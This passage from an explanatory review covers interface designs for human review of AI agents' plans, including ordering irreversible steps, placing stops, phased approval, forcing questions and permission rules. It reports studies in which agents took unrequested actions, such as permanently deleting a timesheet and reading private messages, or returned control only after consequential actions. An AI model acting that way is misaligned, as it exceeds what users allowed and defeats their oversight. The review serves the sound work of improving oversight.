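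The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (an average of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). The quiz found no significant difference in comprehension, but two of its three questions were about the existing software, so it was a poor measure of how well people understood the plan. The developers may have had good reasons for their confidence, such as the tests they had added. But the clearer work record tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers, so greater willingness to approve is weak evidence that a design works.

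Waypoint can fail because the agent that writes the plan also decides what to fold away. If the agent considers clearing out old backups a routine detail, it may fold away step 5 of the database plan, where few people look. Waypoint instructs the agent to reread its draft for hidden assumptions, but the agent can only list the ones it recognises.

Felder and colleagues didn't report where in the plans the requests fell, so we don't know whether the last phases got more attention than they would have in plan mode. Seven of the 32 sessions contained no requests or comments. Waypoint also changed both how the agent wrote the plan and how the plan looked, so we can't tell from the experiment which feature made the difference.

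Interfaces can also help people act on a late step by letting them change it without reopening everything else. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that lets people revise a whole plan or a chosen part of it. People in the user study combined different ways of editing, with trade-offs between effort, control and risk.

### Irreversible steps at the top

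A simpler change is to open the plan with a list of the steps that nobody can undo. For the database plan, it would read:

- Step 5 clears out the old backup files.
- Step 9 deletes the old table.
- Step 11 emails every customer in the new database.

The agent would still carry out the steps in their original order. The reviewer would see these three before getting tired, and even someone who stopped after one page would see them.

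Support for this design comes from related fields. Developers commented on more of the known problem files when those files came first, and Degani and Wiener recommended putting critical items near the top of cockpit checklists. No study found so far has tested the design on an agent's plan.

The list's usefulness depends on how accurately the tool sorts the steps. Step 5 combines a routine change, pointing the nightly backup at the new database, with an irreversible one, and a tool that gives each step a single label could easily mark the whole step as routine. Software could search for commands that delete, pay, send or publish, but a plan in ordinary language may not name any commands.

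Step 3, which leaves out the older customers, wouldn't be on the list either. Including what each step depends on in its line would help, for example: "Deletes the old table. No backup will remain, and the new database holds only customers from the past two years." That would also reduce causal distance, much like the linked statement of consequences that Hossain and colleagues tested on permission prompts.

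A list at the top may also make the rest of the plan seem less important. That is acceptable when the other steps are easy to reverse, but a reviewer who stops reading after the list won't notice if it is incomplete.

### Where to stop the agent

For users to review a later step close to when it happens, the agent has to stop during the work, because changing the page doesn't affect that timing. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues worked out where such stops would save the most time.

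In an initial study, eight people supervised agents that booked travel, filled shopping carts, processed invoices, edited images and played a cooking game. In four of the five tasks, people checked the work only at the end. If the result looked wrong, they usually skimmed the whole history and then went through it from the first step until they found the error. Two people who knew the cooking game well went straight to the important moments. In five of the 40 attempts, people failed to identify an error. In three of those, they had noticed an unexpected result but assumed the agent would correct its early mistake later.

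Starting at the beginning makes sense when an early error can spoil everything after it, but it also means reading more steps to reach a later error. These people were looking for an error in finished work, though, so their behaviour doesn't show that they would neglect the end of a plan.

Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take over at any time, but six people said they were still unsure when to look. But *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes some users stopping a web agent unprompted to prevent mistakes, especially ones they couldn't recover from. They often did this in tasks they had already had to repeat.

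Zhou and colleagues turned the pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next stop after step *j*. The expected time the user needs for the rest of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *check* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*search* + *correct* + *repeat* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *Check* is the time to judge whether the work so far is right. *Search* is the time to inspect each step from *i* + 1 to *m*, *correct* is the time to tell the agent what went wrong, and *repeat* is the time for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task after step *j*, with the later stops in the best places. A computer can find the best set of stops by working backwards from the last step, where there is always a check.

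In a hypothetical task with two steps, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and repeating a step takes 60. If step 1 is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat both steps. If the user had checked after step 1, the agent would have had to repeat only that step.

| Chance that each step is right | Stop after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
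| 80% | 57.5 seconds | 63.5 seconds |
| 95% | 27.9 seconds | 21.3 seconds |

These averages include the chance that the agent gets a repeated step wrong again. They leave out the first run and the time spent writing corrections, which are the same on average with or without the extra stop. The extra stop saves 6 seconds with the less reliable agent but adds nearly 7 with the more reliable one.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the method on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and the cooking game in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Everyone tried both the calculated stops and a single check at the end. The stops reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider.

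Stops cut the total time by about 29% when the error was early and 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was late. We would expect this if stops save time mainly by sparing people from redoing the steps after an error. The design therefore saves the least time on errors in later steps, which reviewers with a near-term bias would overlook.

### Saving time and preventing harm

The formula minimises time, so a step that takes one second to carry out gets little weight, even if it destroys a company's records. In a simulation with 16 steps, the calculated stops came after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, the only check came at the end. About 15% of runs would still contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and the user would not look until it was too late to prevent it. Agents have become more reliable since the experiment, so the method would now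 recommend fewer stops, however dangerous the remaining errors.

Someone could represent the loss by giving the deletion a very long repeat time, which would favour a stop just before it. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk in the costs and making some stops mandatory before high-stakes actions, but they leave both to future work.

The formula also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check, although the eight people in the first study sometimes didn't. The experiment measured time and preferences but didn't report how many errors people missed. Most of its trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to be alert.

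A mistaken confirmation could make things worse, because once a user has confirmed a step, the method treats everything before it as correct. Suppose the agent in the database plan stops after step 4, and the user confirms the step because the number of copied records matches the number selected. If something looks wrong later, the search begins at step 5, and nobody goes back to the two-year cut-off in step 3.

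### Approving one phase at a time

At the stops proposed by Zhou and colleagues, people judge whether the work so far is right, whereas in phase-by-phase approval they decide whether the agent may do the next part. The database plan could have four phases: copying the records (steps 1 to 4), switching to the new system (5 to 8), deleting the old table (9), and telling customers (10 to 12). The reviewer would approve the deletion separately, more than a week later, when the results of the first eight steps are available.

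Approving each phase separately reduces execution distance, and page distance too if each screen shows only one phase. It may increase causal distance, because steps 3 and 5 would be on screens the reviewer approved days earlier. The approval screen for the deletion should therefore repeat those steps. Someone also has to be available to approve each phase, and a reviewer who sees only the first phase can't object to the plan's direction before work begins.

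Some coding tools already divide planning differently. According to Felder and colleagues, Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit produce a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and the user reviews each document before the agent writes the next. This gives the technical plan its own review, but all the reviews may still happen before the agent does any work, so the user would approve a deletion almost as far ahead of its execution as before.

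Phases also need to end before consequential actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a type of failure in which agents hand back control only after a consequential action has begun or finished. If the third phase of the database plan ran from step 8 to step 10, the user would approve a week of monitoring and get control back only after the deletion.

Chen and colleagues recommend combining a preview of the whole plan with a confirmation before any action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Low-risk navigation could go ahead with a log and a check afterwards. This seems a better rule for placing stops than equal phases or saved minutes, at least where the possible harm is large. However, they didn't test it.

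### Making people think first

The designs so far show reviewers what they need to check when they need to check it, but reviewers can still glance at it and approve. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people to make them think before accepting an answer. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three interfaces for a simulated AI with designs that showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. They analysed the answers of 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate substitute for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. In the first interface, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In the second, they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for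 the suggestion.

The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. In those cases, people with a forcing function chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who had the AI but no forcing function. For the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, the rates were 26% and 30%, a difference that chance could explain. People with a forcing function found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for those with the AI alone and 49% for those with no AI, so forcing people to think undid only part of the harm of a bad suggestion. Forcing functions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

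Later results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces for high-stakes decisions. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence didn't significantly improve how they used the AI's advice, and people who were given reflective questions still tended to follow wrong advice.

All of these people were judging single recommendations. Ghosh and colleagues applied the method to agents' plans. Their 214 participants reviewed plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Four of the plans had six steps, and the researchers had planted a flaw in three of those four. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

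People who answered the question about failure accepted flawed work most often, and people who answered the question about assumptions accepted it least often. The difference between these two groups was statistically clear, but neither group differed clearly from the people who only clicked the button. So the experiment gives some reason to prefer questions about assumptions to questions about failure, but little reason to think that either is better than no question.

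Even the preference is uncertain, because two analyses of the accuracy of people's feedback conflict. In the simple comparison, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In the second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between people, that group's odds of being accurate were less than half the button group's. The second analysis also indicates that people did better on flawed plans, while the simple scores show they did worse. Both reversals would make sense if the second analysis had swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers, but that is a guess.

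The set-up also differed from plan approval. Participants saw the finished draft with the plan and rated both before the question appeared. Asking the question before people rate anything might work better, since they wouldn't yet have an opinion to defend.

In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some participants to read steps they had skipped. Designers would want this effect for late steps, and it may be useful even if the answers to the questions aren't. One person was unsure how to start checking a draft until the question about assumptions led them back to a step that relied on information the AI didn't have.

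### Predicting the end state

The interface could also keep the approve button disabled until the reviewer predicts what the plan will do. For the database plan, the question might be, "A customer last ordered three years ago. Where will her record be when the plan is finished?" To answer, the reviewer has to find step 3, notice step 5 and follow both to step 9. This targets causal distance more directly than any change to the layout.

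No study found so far has tested this on agents' plans. The closest design is one of three forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested, in which people chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's choice. It did no better than the other two.

The wording of the question would matter a lot. If people were asked only what the system will look like afterwards, most would probably answer that all the customers will be in the new database, which just repeats the goal. The question about the old customer is better, but whoever wrote it would already have to suspect a problem with old customers.

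An interface could avoid this problem by picking real records at random and asking the reviewer what will happen to each. If 30% of customers haven't ordered for two years, three random records would include at least one of them about 66% of the time. The agent could then test the plan on a copy of the database and show what happened to the same records. Without that test, the reviewer's prediction can't be reliably checked, because the agent may share the same mistaken belief.

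### Imagining that the plan has failed

*What Does Success Look Like?* (2025) describes the premortem as a management technique in which a team imagines that its project has failed, suggests possible causes and plans how to prevent them. A reviewer of the database plan might have to imagine that, three months from now, customers are complaining that their accounts have disappeared, and explain why.

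The question about failure in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues is the closest thing to a test, and its poor result is discouraging. But to answer it, people had to choose one step and imagine that it changed or went wrong. In the database plan, the records disappear because every step works as written. Someone who imagined the copying in step 3 failing would think about error messages and retries, and might never ask which customers the copying leaves out.

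The question was supposed to make people follow the consequences of a change, but the interviews suggest that many used it to double-check whether the plan was logical. One participant called it "more mental work than I expected". A premortem takes even more imagination, and a tired reviewer could complete it with a stock answer such as "there was a bug". No study found so far has tested premortems on people reviewing agents' plans.

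An AI model can do some of this work. In *PreFlect* (2026), a model examines an agent's plan before the agent acts, looks for errors like those in earlier failures and revises the plan. The model must limit itself to the two most critical errors and focus on those that would make the task fail. The database plan might pass, since it completes the move the company asked for. A person would still have to decide whether losing the old customers counts as failure.

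### When a required step becomes a click

Each action an interface requires of reviewers adds work, and people may learn to get through it without thinking. People already approve dangerous commands more often as a session goes on. None of the experiments with these designs followed the same people for weeks, so they can't show whether a useful question still helps after someone has answered it dozens of times.

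*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how a safeguard that looks sensible can end in routine approval. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. One group approved every action individually. Another first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

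The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action that went too far, people in this group approved it 133 times out of 199 (67%), while people who decided on each action individually let 40% of the same actions through. The second group saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average compared with 18, but this didn't make them more careful.

The two approval rates aren't quite comparable, because people who had chosen "never" didn't get prompts for those actions. That can't explain the whole difference, because the group with rules let 60% of the excessive actions through even after counting everything that the "never" rules blocked. Some of the later recruits were assigned only to this group, which weakens the comparison. The day was also fictional, and a user might welcome some of the excessive actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

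Among the people who saw the permanent deletion and had to decide, 12 of 34 in the first group and 17 of 29 in the second approved it, even though nobody had asked for the deletion. Listing irreversible steps with a box to tick beside each therefore wouldn't ensure that people object to an unrequested one.

A question that people can answer only by reading the plan is harder to click through than a checkbox. It also takes longer, so it makes most sense for the few steps that could do lasting damage. If every small code change came with the same question, people would soon give a standard answer. Waypoint avoids that problem by requiring no answers, but then a reviewer who says nothing may have agreed or may never have looked.

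An approval step can fail even when the reviewer reads carefully and makes the right decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval click may be recorded without affecting what happens next. Its author recommends tracing a proposed action from the approval to the lasting change, and deliberately causing the failures the approval step is supposed to handle. The author's own approval queue failed this audit. For the database plan, a company could run the agent on a copy of the database, reject the deletion, and check whether the old table is still there.
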